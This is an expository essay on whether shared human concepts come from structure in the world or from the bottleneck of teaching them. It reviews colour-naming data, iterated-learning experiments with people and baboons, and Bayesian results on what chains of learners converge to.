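# Are Human Concepts Shaped by the World or by the Bottleneck of Teaching Them?

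## What could make people share the same concepts?

A concept is a mental grouping, named or not, that lets a person treat different things as the same for some purpose. Someone who has the concept of a dog can meet a breed they have never seen and still expect it to bark. People share many of these groupings, and there are two common explanations. One is that the world is already divided into kinds, so anyone who looks will find roughly the same ones. The other is that people pass concepts on to each other through a few examples, and only compact, easily learned concepts survive.

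The agreement has limits, and colour is the best-known example. English has separate basic words for green and blue. Among 120 languages, Kay and Maffi, in *Green and Blue*, counted only 30 that do the same. Sixty-eight have a single word for green-or-blue, which linguists translate as "grue", and another 15 have a word that covers black as well. But words for the sun, water and human beings belong to the basic vocabulary across languages, according to *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*. Languages also seem to have a way to name a dog wherever people live with dogs. A good account of shared concepts has to explain why languages agree in naming dogs but differ over blue.

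### Words and the concepts behind them

The meaning of a word is what speakers of a language conventionally use it to convey. A category system divides a range of things, such as all colours, among a set of words, so English and a language with "grue" have different category systems for the same range. Some concepts are not categories, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts* gives the examples of individual people, length and numbers. But the debate about why people share concepts is mostly about categories, which researchers mostly study through words because words are easy to record.

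Words are imperfect evidence of concepts, though, because people can have a concept without a word for it. Cantonese has a different word for each of the four grandparents, while most varieties of English have only two (Carr, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*). English speakers can still tell a maternal grandmother from a paternal one.

People can also share a word without quite sharing the concept. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person saw every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not guessing. Yet two random people agreed on only about half of the judgments. By clustering people with similar answers, the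 researchers estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty versions of the concept behind even a common noun. Participants also expected far more agreement than there was. The estimate is based on how people relate finches to other animals, not on which birds they would call finches, so two people could disagree about the whale and the penguin and still call the same birds finches.

### Four possible sources of agreement

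In *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, Steels and Belpaeme (2005) wanted to build robots that could agree on colour words. They named three influences on the categories a group ends up with: its members' bodies, the world around them and their culture. Culture covers both the limits on teaching and the demands of conversation, which are different enough that it makes sense to count four influences.

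The world can lead people to the same concepts because some features tend to occur together. An animal with feathers very probably has a beak and lays eggs, so a learner who only tracks which features go together will form the concept of a bird. Steels and Belpaeme describe this as the empiricist view, in which people with similar senses and surroundings form the same categories on their own, then learn a language by attaching labels to them. This view explains the concept "dog" better than the concept "blue", because the spectrum has no gaps.

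Learners can also agree because they are alike. Any set of examples fits more than one grouping, so learners need some basis for choosing. *Using Category Structures to Test Iterated Learning* (2008) defines inductive biases as the assumptions that let learners choose between hypotheses that fit the data equally well. The senses also influence this choice by making certain differences easier to notice.

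Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues (2009), in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns*, tested the effect of the senses by varying only the colour discrimination of simulated learners. These agents began with no colour words and a single category for the whole spectrum. In each round a speaker and a hearer saw two or more colours, the speaker named one, and the hearer guessed which. Speakers split a category whenever it failed to separate the colours they saw. Each isolated group settled on about 10 to 20 colour words. In some runs the agents had human colour discrimination, which is finer in some parts of the spectrum than in others, and in other runs it was uniform. The word systems of groups with uniform discrimination differed from one another about 1.14 times as much as those of groups with human discrimination. Comparing randomly shifted versions of real languages'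 colour systems with the originals gives the same ratio. In principle, then, a small bias in colour vision is enough to make unconnected groups more alike, though the effect was modest and no two groups ended up with the same system.

The transmission bottleneck is the limit on how many examples one learner can pass to the next. It matters most in iterated learning, in which each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. Kirby (2017) explains why in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*. When names for things follow a pattern, a learner can fill in the gaps, but without a pattern the learner has to meet every pairing of name and thing, and any pairing missed is lost. Over many generations, the patterned parts of a language last and the rest decays. What counts as a pattern depends on the learner's biases, so the bottleneck alone doesn't determine which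 pattern emerges, but it can greatly magnify a slight preference.

Finally, communicative need is how often people have reason to talk about a given thing. Old Japanese had a “grue” word, *ao*, which covered both green and blue, and a separate word for green appeared some time after 750. In *Sunlight exposure cannot explain “grue” languages*, Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023) attribute this change to a growing need to tell things apart by colour, because they know of no matching change in Japanese sunlight.

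These explanations differ in what should happen when either the learners or the world changes and the other stays the same.

| Main source of agreement | Same world, different learners | Same learners, different world |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the world | Concepts stay much the same, as long as the new learners can detect the structure | Concepts follow the new structure |
| Shared senses and biases | Concepts change with the learners | Concepts stay much the same |
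| Transmission bottleneck | Concepts drift toward whatever the new learners find easy, even if their preference is weak | Concepts change only if the new world makes other groupings easier to learn |
| Communicative need | Concepts stay the same if the new learners talk about the same things | Concepts change if people now have other things to talk about |

An experimenter can also test the bottleneck and communicative need more directly, without changing the world or the learners, by showing each learner fewer examples or giving people a different task to do with their words. In *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, Perfors and Navarro (2011) changed the world instead. They had chains of people learn and pass on invented names for 36 squares, and the names came to divide the squares by size or by shade depending on where they had left a gap. They ran only two chains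 in each condition.

### Eight objects in two groups

A small example helps show what a bias does. Take eight objects, one for each combination of size (large or small), colour (black or white) and shape (square or triangle), and sort them into two groups of four, A and B. There are 70 ways to do this. The size rule puts everything large in A and everything small in B. An arbitrary-looking list might instead put the large black square, the large white triangle, the small black triangle and the small white square in A, and the other four in B. Knowing one or even two of an object's features doesn't help a learner place it in A or B on that list, so the learner more or less has to memorise it. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins gave people sorting problems like these in 1961. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (2014) recounts that rules like the size rule are the easiest to learn and lists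 like this one are the hardest.

Suppose a learner learns that the large black square is an A and the small black square is a B. Twenty of the 70 sortings still fit, including both the size rule and the list. A learner with no preferences gives each of them a probability of 5% and can only guess where each of the other six objects goes, because half of the 20 sortings put it in A and half put it in B.

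A prior is the weight a learner gives to each possibility before it sees any data. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 50% chance that a single feature determines the sorting. It divides half of its belief evenly among the six one-feature rules and the other half evenly among the remaining 64 sortings. Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by how well each possibility fits the data, then gives the size rule a probability of 36% after the same two examples. After four examples, two large and two small, the probability is 68%, compared with 17% for the learner without preferences.

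A category system is simpler if it can be described more briefly. For example, "the large ones" is shorter than a list of four objects. Carr and colleagues turn this into a prior by measuring the description in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each extra bit halves the category system's weight. The learner that favors single-feature rules fits this scheme, since its starting weights are equivalent to about 3.6 bits for a one-feature rule and 7 bits for any other sorting.

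Informativeness is how accurately a listener can recover what a speaker meant from the word used. The size rule has much less of an advantage here. Under either sorting, a listener who hears "A" has a one-in-four chance of picking the right object. The size rule does better only if near misses get partial credit, because a random guess will differ from the intended object in one feature on average, compared with one and a half for the list. Using one word for all eight objects would be simpler still, but the listener would have no idea which object was meant. Eight separate words would remove all doubt, but each would have to be learned.

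The transmission bottleneck is a limit on how many examples pass from one learner to another. It is different from the Information Bottleneck, a mathematical trade-off between the bits a vocabulary uses and the accuracy it gives. That trade-off applies to any vocabulary, even one that nobody has to teach.

### Why the sources are hard to separate

Learners' biases could come from the world. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, suggests viewing evolution as the equivalent of "pre-training" on a large set of data. Ancestors who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have been unlikely to survive. If this view is right, a bias that seems to be just a property of the learner is partly a result of the environments in which our ancestors evolved.

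Experience within a single lifetime could have the same effect. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, trained a neural network on about 10,000 everyday sorting problems, such as telling healthy food from unhealthy food by its sodium, fat and protein. In most of these problems, only a few features mattered. When they gave the network the sorting problems with eight objects, its difficulties resembled those of people. A preference for simple rules may therefore be something learners pick up from a world where simple rules often work. However, a large language model wrote the training problems. The researchers checked that the problems had the same statistical properties as real datasets, but language models learn from human writing, and people also chose what to measure in the real datasets, so human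 concepts may already have been in the training material.

Concepts that fit the world also tend to be easy to teach. Suppose the only objects were large black squares and small white triangles. Size, colour and shape would all give the same two groups, and one example of each would be enough to teach them. If those groups survived, that would not help us tell whether the world or teaching had shaped them, and the concept of a dog may well be like this. Similarly, Carr and colleagues found that learners who favour simple systems can appear to favour informative ones, because they can end up with compact categories, which put similar things together.

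Words for blue show how hard it is to separate the causes of shared concepts outside the laboratory. Josserand, Meeussen and colleagues (2021), in *Environment and culture shape both the colour lexicon and the genetics*, studied 142 populations and found that a separate word for blue is rarer where ultraviolet light is stronger, and more common in larger populations and those closer to lakes. They suggest that ultraviolet light yellows the lens of the eye, which then lets less blue light through. On that account, the world affects vocabulary through the senses, and it is hard to say which of the two is responsible. Hardy and colleagues object that the visual system corrects for a yellowed lens, and that strong sunlight coincides with simpler technology and so with less need for colour words. The correlation alone is consistent with both explanations.

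### The question for AI

People learn from limited data and cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths points out that machines need not share either limit. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which he compares to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech, and one machine can directly copy what another has learned. An AI system without the bottleneck might form quite different concepts from ours if the bottleneck is the main thing that shapes human concepts, but it should arrive at much the same ones if the world is. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes roughly the second prediction for many kinds of mind. Language models make it harder to tell which explanation is right, because they learn from text by people whose concepts have already passed through the bottleneck.

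## What happens to a language passed along a chain of learners?

Suppose there are 27 pictures, each with its own unrelated word. A learner sees 14 of them with their words and then has to name all 27. Even someone with a perfect memory has to guess the other 13. A second learner then sees a random 14 of the first learner's answers, guesses included, and names all 27 for a third. Each original word has a 14 in 27 chance of being shown to the next learner, so after five learners only about one of the 27 is left.

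The next learner cannot tell a guess from an original word. If the first learner never sees the word for a blue spiralling square and uses the word for the red one, the second learner cannot find out that the two squares once had different names, and the distinction is lost unless someone reinvents it. But guesses that follow a pattern tend to spread. A learner who notices that a few spiralling things share a word may use it for other spiralling things too, and Kirby points out that the next learner then has clearer evidence of the pattern.

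A language with a single word for everything, which researchers call degenerate, would be passed on unchanged, since one example is enough to learn it. A compositional language, in which parts of a word stand for parts of its meaning, can also be passed on unchanged while keeping all its distinctions. Say the 27 pictures are all the combinations of three colours, three shapes and three movements, and each word has one syllable for each feature. Then a learner needs only nine syllables and their order, and the words for a random 14 pictures will include all nine syllables more than 99.8% of the time.

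### Simulations with and without a bottleneck

*Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) simulated speakers who learned from one another, starting from an unstructured system. Their language changed a great deal, even though the simulation included no biological evolution and no reward for being understood. Other researchers built similar simulations with very different kinds of learner. According to Kirby's later review, these usually produced compositional languages, and up to a point they did so faster when each learner saw less of the language.

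Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, compared chains of learners with and without a bottleneck. Each learner was a simple neural network that linked meanings to strings of letters, and each meaning had three features, each with five possible values. In 1,000 runs without a bottleneck, every learner saw the previous learner's word for every object. Most of these runs settled on an unstructured language, because a learner who has seen all the words can memorise them. In another 1,000 runs, each learner saw words for only about 40% of the objects, and after 50 generations highly compositional languages were common.

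The structure of the simulated world also affected which languages survived, even though the simulation was designed to study teaching. Highly compositional languages appeared more often when the objects had many features in common. A learner who has worked out which part of a word means "blue" can reuse that part for other blue objects, which helps much more when many objects are blue.

The published results for the two conditions came from worlds with different numbers of objects, so the comparison was not fully controlled. Smith, in *Learning biases and language evolution*, repeated it with the same 31 objects in both conditions and found a clearer difference. Without a bottleneck, the languages remained unstructured, but when learners saw about 60% of the language, every run ended with a highly compositional one.

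Smith then tried 81 rules for how the network learns. With 63 of them, a learner could not pick up a compositional language even after seeing all of it. With another 16, a learner could pick one up, but a chain of learners could not preserve it through the bottleneck. Only the remaining two let a chain build a compositional language from scratch. Learners with those two rules preferred to use a different word for each meaning and to link parts of words to parts of meanings.

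### An alien language

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran chains like these with people. They told university students they would be learning an alien language with words for coloured moving shapes. The 27 pictures showed every combination of shape (square, circle or triangle), colour (black, blue or red) and movement (horizontal, bouncing or spiralling). The first student in each chain learned random words of two to four syllables. Each student saw 14 of the pictures with their words, six times each, and then typed a word for each of the 27. A new random 14 of those answers became the next student's lesson.

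The experiment used four chains of ten students. None knew that their answers would go to someone else, and many did not even notice that the test included new pictures. They were trying to reproduce the language, so any improvement was unintentional.

The researchers measured errors by comparing each student's word for a picture with the previous student's word, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The average error fell by 0.75 from the start of the chains to the end. Toward the end of some chains, students reproduced all 27 of the previous student's answers exactly, including the 13 they had never seen.

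Later students could name pictures they hadn't seen before because the language had few words left, and those words followed simple rules that a student could work out. By the fourth student in one chain, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally. By the sixth, *poi* meant most spiralling things, but some of the blue and red ones still had their own words. By the eighth, those exceptions had gone, and the language had five words: *tuge* for horizontal things, *poi* for spiralling things, and a separate word for each of the three shapes when they bounced.

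All four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours. One student concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". But the pictures varied as much in colour as in shape and movement, with three of each, so the world of the experiment cannot explain why colour was lost. Kirby and colleagues suggest the reason could be that people expect words to refer to the shapes of things more than to their colour or texture. The bottleneck forced the students to lose some distinctions, but their own biases seem to have determined which ones.

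In a second experiment, with four new chains, the researchers secretly filtered what each student saw. If a word in the lesson applied to several pictures, they kept one of those pictures at random and left out the others. A word that covered many things could therefore no longer spread by covering them. This table gives the number of different words in each of the four chains:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
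|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| After 1 student | 17, 17, 24, 23 | 23, 26, 11, 19 |
| After 5 students | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 21, 16, 17, 17 |
| After 10 students | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

The filtered languages also became easier to learn, with errors falling by 0.43 on average, but this time the words were made of parts. Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, describe one in which *ne-* meant black and *la-* blue, *-ho-* circle and *-ki-* triangle, and *-plo* bouncing and *-pilu* spiralling, so a bouncing black triangle was a *nekiplo*. Three of the four chains still ended with 16 words or fewer for 27 pictures, so some pictures shared a word.

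The simulated learners had built compositional languages without a filter, but Smith showed that the learners that succeeded already favoured a different word for each meaning. If the students had the same preference, it was too weak to stop them from merging words.

### Learning, communication and both

People who want to be understood have a reason to avoid ambiguous words, even though nobody filters those words out of a real language. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced the filter with conversation. Two people learned the same random words for pictures of three shapes in four textures, then played a game in which they took turns typing a word for the other to use to pick the right picture out of several. In some chains, a new pair then learned the words that one of the two players had used by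 the end. In others, the same two people kept playing.

Kirby reports that the chains of new pairs developed compositional languages, in which one end of each word gave the shape and the other gave the texture. When the same two people kept playing, their words hardly changed and remained largely unstructured.

If people only have to learn a language for the 27 alien pictures, a degenerate one is the easiest and has no disadvantage. If they only have to communicate, 27 unrelated words work as well as any others, and two people who already know them all gain nothing by reorganising them. But when new people have to both learn the language and communicate with it, a compositional language has the advantage, because it is the easiest one to learn that still has a different word for every picture.

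*Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity* (Smith, Tamariz and Kirby, 2013) tested this reasoning in a simulation small enough to list every possible language. Four meanings and four possible words give 256 languages, of which only four are degenerate and four are fully compositional. The simulated learners preferred languages with short descriptions, and the researchers could also make speakers avoid words that would be ambiguous in context.

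All the chains started from unstructured languages. With new learners in every generation and no penalty for ambiguity, most ended up with degenerate languages. When the same pair kept talking and avoided ambiguity, they kept their original unstructured language. When new learners also avoided ambiguity, compositional languages were the most common result. The researchers built the preference for short descriptions into the learners, so we cannot learn from the simulation whether people share it. The simulation does show that a general preference for simplicity and a need to be understood would be enough to produce compositional languages when each generation has new learners.

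Something similar happens when people draw instead of using words. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Garrod and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a drawing game and developed a separate, unrelated symbol for each idea. Theisen-White and colleagues ran a similar game as a chain of new pairs, with ideas such as a teacher, a school, a firefighter and a fire station. Over time, one part of each drawing came to stand for the field, such as teaching, and another for the type of thing, such as a person or a building.

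### When nobody supplies the categories

The alien pictures came in three distinct colours, shapes and movements, so the experimenters had already sorted them into categories for the students. The chains might just have reproduced those categories. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open-Ended, Continuous World*, avoided this by using random triangles. A computer drew each one by joining three random points in a square. About six quadrillion triangles are possible, with no obvious gaps between one type and the next. Each person learned words for 48 triangles and then named 96 new ones. The next person learned the names given to half of these.

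Each of the four chains had ten people and started with 48 words. Three chains ended with six or seven words and the fourth with one, *mika*, which meant any triangle. In the other three, the words mostly grouped triangles by shape and size, regardless of where the triangles were or which way they pointed. The boundaries between the groups varied from chain to chain.

People who had not learned any of the words also relied on shape and size when the researchers asked them to rate how similar the triangles looked. This suggests that the chains used the same features because people see triangles in much the same way. The exact boundaries between each chain's categories seem to have depended more on chance. A chain of learners can therefore create categories that don't already exist in the world, but separate chains in this experiment created different ones.

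People in five chains even independently came up with the same word, *kiki*, for very thin or very small triangles. Earlier experiments had found that people associate this word with pointed shapes, so this agreement, too, probably came from the learners.

In a second experiment, Carr and colleagues tried to prevent people from merging so many words by letting them use each word no more than three times when naming the triangles for the next person. This kept the number of words up, but the words did not develop meaningful parts. The average error fell only from 80% to 66%. One possible reason is that a syllable for "blue" is much easier to invent when the pictures come in three distinct colours than a syllable for some range of triangles. However, the limit also differed from the earlier filter, because a word could have up to three meanings and people were openly told to find another word.

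In the third experiment, pairs of people used the words to pick out triangles from a set of six. In two of the four chains, the words developed recurring parts. In one of these, *piku* often meant that a triangle was small or thin, and the three thinnest triangles were all called *pikupiku*. But there were many exceptions, and many participants could not explain how their language worked. The task was also very hard, and even the most successful pair got only 46 out of 96 right, when guessing would have given about 16. So the need to communicate can produce some structure even without ready-made categories, but the result was much less tidy than with the alien pictures.

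### Chains of baboons

Baboons have no language that could affect how they do in an experiment. Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, trained 15 of them to use a touch screen. The screen showed a grid of 16 squares, four of them red, and after 0.4 seconds the red squares turned white. The baboon then had to touch those four squares, and got food if at least three were right. Each baboon did this with 50 grids, and the squares it touched became the red squares in the next baboon's grids. The baboons could not see each other's screens.

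The researchers ran six chains and analysed 12 generations of each. The baboons copied 37% of the grids perfectly in the first generation and 72% by the twelfth. More and more grids also had four connected squares, like Tetris pieces, although only 6.2% of all possible patterns do.

The baboons were better at connected patterns than at others only in the chains, and their advantage grew as more of these patterns built up. When the same baboons were given random grids, they did worse on the connected patterns, which suggests that connected squares are not easier to remember in themselves. It seems that each pattern became easier to copy because there were others like it, as is true of words in a regular language.

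The chains also favoured different shapes, although after a correction for multiple comparisons this was clear in only two of the six. Claidière and colleagues ran the same procedure with individual baboons copying their own earlier answers. In later generations, the odds of a connected pattern were 30% higher when the grids passed from one baboon to another than when each baboon copied itself.

This experiment shows that a chain can produce regular patterns without language or any intention to teach or communicate. It is weaker evidence about concepts, because the grids did not stand for anything. The bottleneck also differed, since the baboons saw every grid and were limited by their memory, whereas the students never saw 13 of the words.

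Tamariz and Kirby had chains of people copy an abstract drawing. As Kirby describes it, the drawings became simpler over time if people had to draw from memory, but stayed just as complex if they could look at the original while copying.

### What the participants bring with them

The human participants were adults who already spoke a language, and all human languages are compositional, so they might have been making the alien language more like their own. Kirby and colleagues reply that this cannot fully explain the results, because participants had the same task in both experiments. If they were only copying their own language, they should have produced words with meaningful parts in both. They did so only in the experiment with a filter, which they knew nothing about.

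Other researchers have used tasks that do not look like language. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, had people memorise meaningless sequences and then recall them one at a time for the next person. The sets of sequences still developed some of the statistical properties of language. These participants also spoke a language, but nothing in the task encouraged them to use it.

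Perhaps the best evidence comes from new sign languages. In Nicaragua, deaf children with no access to an existing language began to develop a shared one when they came together at school, and later groups of children learned it from them. Kirby notes that people who improvise gestures for a moving object usually show how it moves and where it goes at the same time. The second and third groups in Nicaragua began to use separate signs for the two. Smith and colleagues saw the same change in some chains of hearing adults who learned gestures from one another. The Nicaraguan children cannot have taken the change from a language they already knew. However, it was not due to learning alone, because they were also using their language to communicate.

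All this makes it unlikely that structure appears only because participants already speak a structured language. It is harder to rule out that their languages affected which categories they ended up with. The students may have dropped colour and kept shape partly because the words they had known since childhood group things by shape and ignore colour. If so, the experiment would be weaker evidence of what people find easy to learn, because its results would partly reflect categories the students had already learned from other people.

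The chains were also short. *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity* acknowledges that laboratory experiments can seem futile when real languages take so much longer to evolve. Some chains did seem to be settling. In the alien language experiment without the filter, the number of words in each chain changed by at most one over the last three students. With the filter, however, one chain dropped from 25 words to 13 in a single step near the end. In the triangle experiment with communication, the structure inside words peaked somewhere between the second and sixth generations and then began to fade.

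A chain of ten learners is long enough to show which way a language is changing, but often too short to show where it will end up. Mathematicians can work out where the language would end up if the chain were endless, and the result depends on how each learner chooses between languages that fit the same examples.

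## Does repeated teaching erase the influence of the world?

In a long enough chain, learners usually lose all trace of the language that the first of them learned. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved the stronger result that, under certain conditions, the learners' prior alone determines where the chain ends up. The prior is what they favoured before they heard any examples. If people met those conditions, the concepts that survive generations of teaching would reveal a lot about human minds but nothing directly about the world.

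A language here is a way of matching things to words, so the result also covers category systems. Each learner starts with a prior, hears some examples, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which is the updated probability of each language. The learner then chooses one language to speak. It could always pick the language with the highest posterior, or it could sample, which means choosing at random in proportion to the posterior, so that a language with a posterior of 70% has a 70% chance of being chosen.

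The theorem is about learners who sample. If they all have the same prior, the probability that someone far down the chain speaks a particular language is the prior probability of that language, regardless of which language came first or how many examples each learner hears.

### Why samplers end up at their prior

Suppose there are only two languages, A and B. Each learner hears one example from the previous learner. 90% of examples point to the speaker's language, and the other 10% point to the other language by mistake. Every learner starts out giving A a probability of 80%.

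A learner who hears an example pointing to A compares 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for A with 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for B, so they give A a probability of 97%. If the example points to B, they compare 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for A with 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B, and give A a probability of 31%.

Now suppose the chain has reached the prior, so the speaker has an 80% chance of using A. Counting the slips, 74% of examples will point to A and 26% to B. The next learner therefore uses A with probability 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31, which is again 80%, so the chain stays at the prior.

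The same is true for any number of languages and any kind of example. Let P(h) be the prior probability of a language h, and P(d|h) the probability that a speaker of h produces the examples d. Let P(d) be how often those examples turn up when the speakers' languages follow the prior. By Bayes' rule, a sampler who hears d chooses h with probability P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d). To find the overall probability that the next learner chooses h, multiply this by P(d) and add up over every set of examples the learner might hear:

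Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h) Σ P(d|h) = P(h)

The two P(d) terms cancel. The last sum is 1 because a speaker of h always produces some set of examples, so only the prior remains.

Showing that the chain approaches the prior from any starting point takes a further step. Each learner's language depends only on the examples from the previous learner, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Mathematicians have long known that such a chain has a single stable set of probabilities, and always approaches it, if it can get from any state to any other and doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. In the example, if the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner speaks A is 37% after one step, 57% after two and 77% after five.

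Those conditions can fail. If speakers never made mistakes, and A and B had nothing in common, a speaker of B could only produce examples of B. Every later learner would learn B, even if they all strongly favoured A.

Griffiths and Kalish explain the result intuitively. The first language is a single piece of evidence that each learner passes on only in weakened form, while the prior affects every learner afresh. They also show that the result holds in a large population where everyone learns from a randomly chosen speaker, as long as all languages are equally useful to their speakers. The share of people who end up speaking each language then equals that language's prior probability.

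The result makes it hard to explain widespread agreement by teaching alone. If people sample, passing a language on reveals their preferences but doesn't strengthen them, so a feature found in nearly all languages must be one that people strongly favoured to begin with.

### Learners who pick the likeliest language

The outcome is different if learners pick the more probable language. With a prior of 80% for A, a learner who hears an example of B thinks B is more likely, by 69% to 31%. Such learners therefore always adopt the language their one example points to, and the prior has no effect. Whichever language the teacher speaks, the learner adopts the other one 10% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends half its time in each language, even though every learner starts out favouring A.

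If the prior for A is 95%, one example of B is no longer enough to make a learner choose B. The comparison is 0.095 for A against 0.045 for B, so every learner picks A and the chain ends at 100% A.

If each learner hears two examples and has the same 95% prior for A, the learner picks B only when both examples point to B. This happens 1% of the time when the speaker uses A and 81% of the time when the speaker uses B. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.01 and from B to A with probability 0.19, and it settles at 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01), or 95% A. This matches the prior only by coincidence, because these learners would also end up at 95% if their prior for A were only 51%.

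| Examples each learner hears | Samplers with a prior of 80% | Learners the samplers need to get halfway there from B | Pickers with a prior of 80% | Pickers with a prior of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% A | 2 | 50% A | 100% A |
| 2 | 80% A | 3 | 95% A | 95% A |
| 3 | 80% A | 5 | 50% A | 99.6% A |
| 10 | 80% A | about 290 | 92% A | 92% A |

The width of the bottleneck affects only how fast the chain reaches its end point for samplers, but it can change the end point itself for pickers. The pickers' results vary irregularly because two or ten examples can be evenly split between the languages, and then even a slight preference determines the choice. The pattern is more regular when there are more languages to choose from.

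In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths calculated the end points for languages that sort four meanings into four classes, as a real language might sort verbs by how they form the past tense. Of the 256 such languages, four are fully regular, with every meaning in the same class. The learners had only a weak preference for regularity. Before they heard any examples, a fully regular language was 1.7 times as probable as one that put every meaning in a different class, and the four regular languages together had 2.3% of the prior. Samplers would end up speaking a regular language 2.3% of the time. Pickers would do so 58% of the time if each heard ten examples, 70% if they heard six and 84% if they heard three.

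Griffiths and Kalish found a similar contrast for compositional languages. Their learners chose among four of these and 256 languages that matched words to meanings without any constraint. When the four compositional languages shared half of the prior, samplers spoke them about half the time, whether they heard few examples or many. Pickers who heard a single example spoke only these four. With ten examples, the other languages appeared, but the chain soon returned to a compositional one. Picking can greatly exaggerate a weak preference but can't create one. When the compositional languages shared only 1% of the prior, pickers never chose them.

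This explains why the bottleneck mattered so much in the earlier simulations of language learning, even though the theorem seems to imply that it shouldn't matter at all. Griffiths and Kalish point out that many learners in those simulations were in effect pickers. Kirby and colleagues add that learners don't have to pick the most likely language every time for the chain to exaggerate the prior. The more strongly they favor that language, the more the chain exaggerates the prior.

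If people are closer to picking, we can't infer a strong bias in the mind from a universal feature of language. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, the strength of a bias may even be unrelated to how common its results are across languages. In the two-example case above, priors of 51% and 98% produce the same outcome. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in the journal version of *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, conclude that culture can shield the strength of an innate bias from natural selection. Selection can't act on the strength of a bias if it makes no difference to the language people end up speaking.

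### Which kind of learner are people?

Picking the most probable language gives a learner the best chance of ending up with the same language as the speaker. But in many experiments, people match probabilities instead. If one answer is right 70% of the time, they give it about 70% of the time, even though they would be right more often if they always gave it. Griffiths and Kalish take this as a reason to expect learners to sample, while noting that researchers had not studied the question in depth for language.

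Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) give some evidence in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, using an experiment based on the sorting problem with eight objects. They showed 117 people pictures of amoebae whose nuclei were large or small, black or white, and round or square. On each trial, a person saw two members of a species and chose which four of the eight possible amoebae belonged to it. Fifteen possible groups always included both examples. A computer then drew two new examples from the chosen group for a later trial, so each person learned from their own earlier answers rather than from another person's.

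The researchers excluded people who seemed to be answering at random, which left 69. Wherever their chains started, these people soon settled into choosing a single-feature rule nearly 70% of the time, which matched the researchers' estimate of the prior for such rules. That estimate came from the same people's choices, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But the starting points did stop mattering, as the theorem predicts.

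The result also counts against strict picking. Two examples from a one-feature group always share that feature, so a one-feature rule always fits them. Pickers with the estimated prior would choose such a rule every time. People sometimes switched to another kind of rule, about as often as samplers would. However, the same spread of answers could come from pickers who made mistakes or had different favourites, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people pick or sample. It also involved no memory and no words, and people may well behave differently when they are learning a vocabulary.

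### What learners can tell from the things themselves

In the proof, learners see things and hear words for them, but the world's only role is to supply things for speakers to name. Which things it supplies can still make a large difference to pickers. Suppose A and B use the same words for half of what people talk about. Examples from that half can't distinguish the languages, so a picker who hears one relies on the prior. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, pickers who have a prior of 80% for A and hear one example then end at 92% A instead of 50%. In this case, the world can only help the language that learners already favour.

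How often a meaning comes up also matters when learners pick the most probable hypothesis. When Dowman and colleagues made some meanings more common than others, the common ones were more likely to be irregular, because learners heard them often enough to preserve the exceptions. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses.

Perfors and Navarro argue that the world has a much more direct influence, and that Griffiths and Kalish ruled it out by assumption. The original proof assumes that learners can infer nothing about which language people speak from seeing which things exist, so P(h|x) = P(h), where h is the language and x is the things the learner has seen. This assumption is doubtful for words that name kinds of things. If all the animals in a place were either very large or very small, someone who had seen them but not yet heard the local language might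 already expect it to have one word for the large animals and another for the small ones.

If so, learners should start from P(h|x), which combines the prior with how well each language suits the things they have seen. Suppose language A sorts things by size, language B sorts them by shade, and the prior is 80% for A. If the things a learner sees are 16 times as likely in a world that suits B as in one that suits A, the learner's probability for A drops to 20% before the learner hears anyone speak. When every learner sees the same things, the earlier derivation still holds with P(h|x) in place of P(h), and a chain of samplers ends at 20% A.

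Different learners see different things, though. Perfors and Navarro show that the chain then ends close to

Σ P(h|x)Q(x)

where the sum covers every collection of things that a learner might see, and Q(x) is how likely the world is to supply it. The formula gives the average expectation of learners who have looked at the world but heard no words. When learners have seen nothing, it reduces to the prior, as Griffiths and Kalish would predict.

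The result is approximate because it depends on what Perfors and Navarro call a representativeness assumption. What any one learner sees must lead to roughly the same expectations as the average over everything learners might see. They describe this as a fairly weak requirement. It is plausible for dogs or cups in a place where everyone sees plenty of them, but less plausible for things that people rarely come across, or that one family sees daily and another never does.

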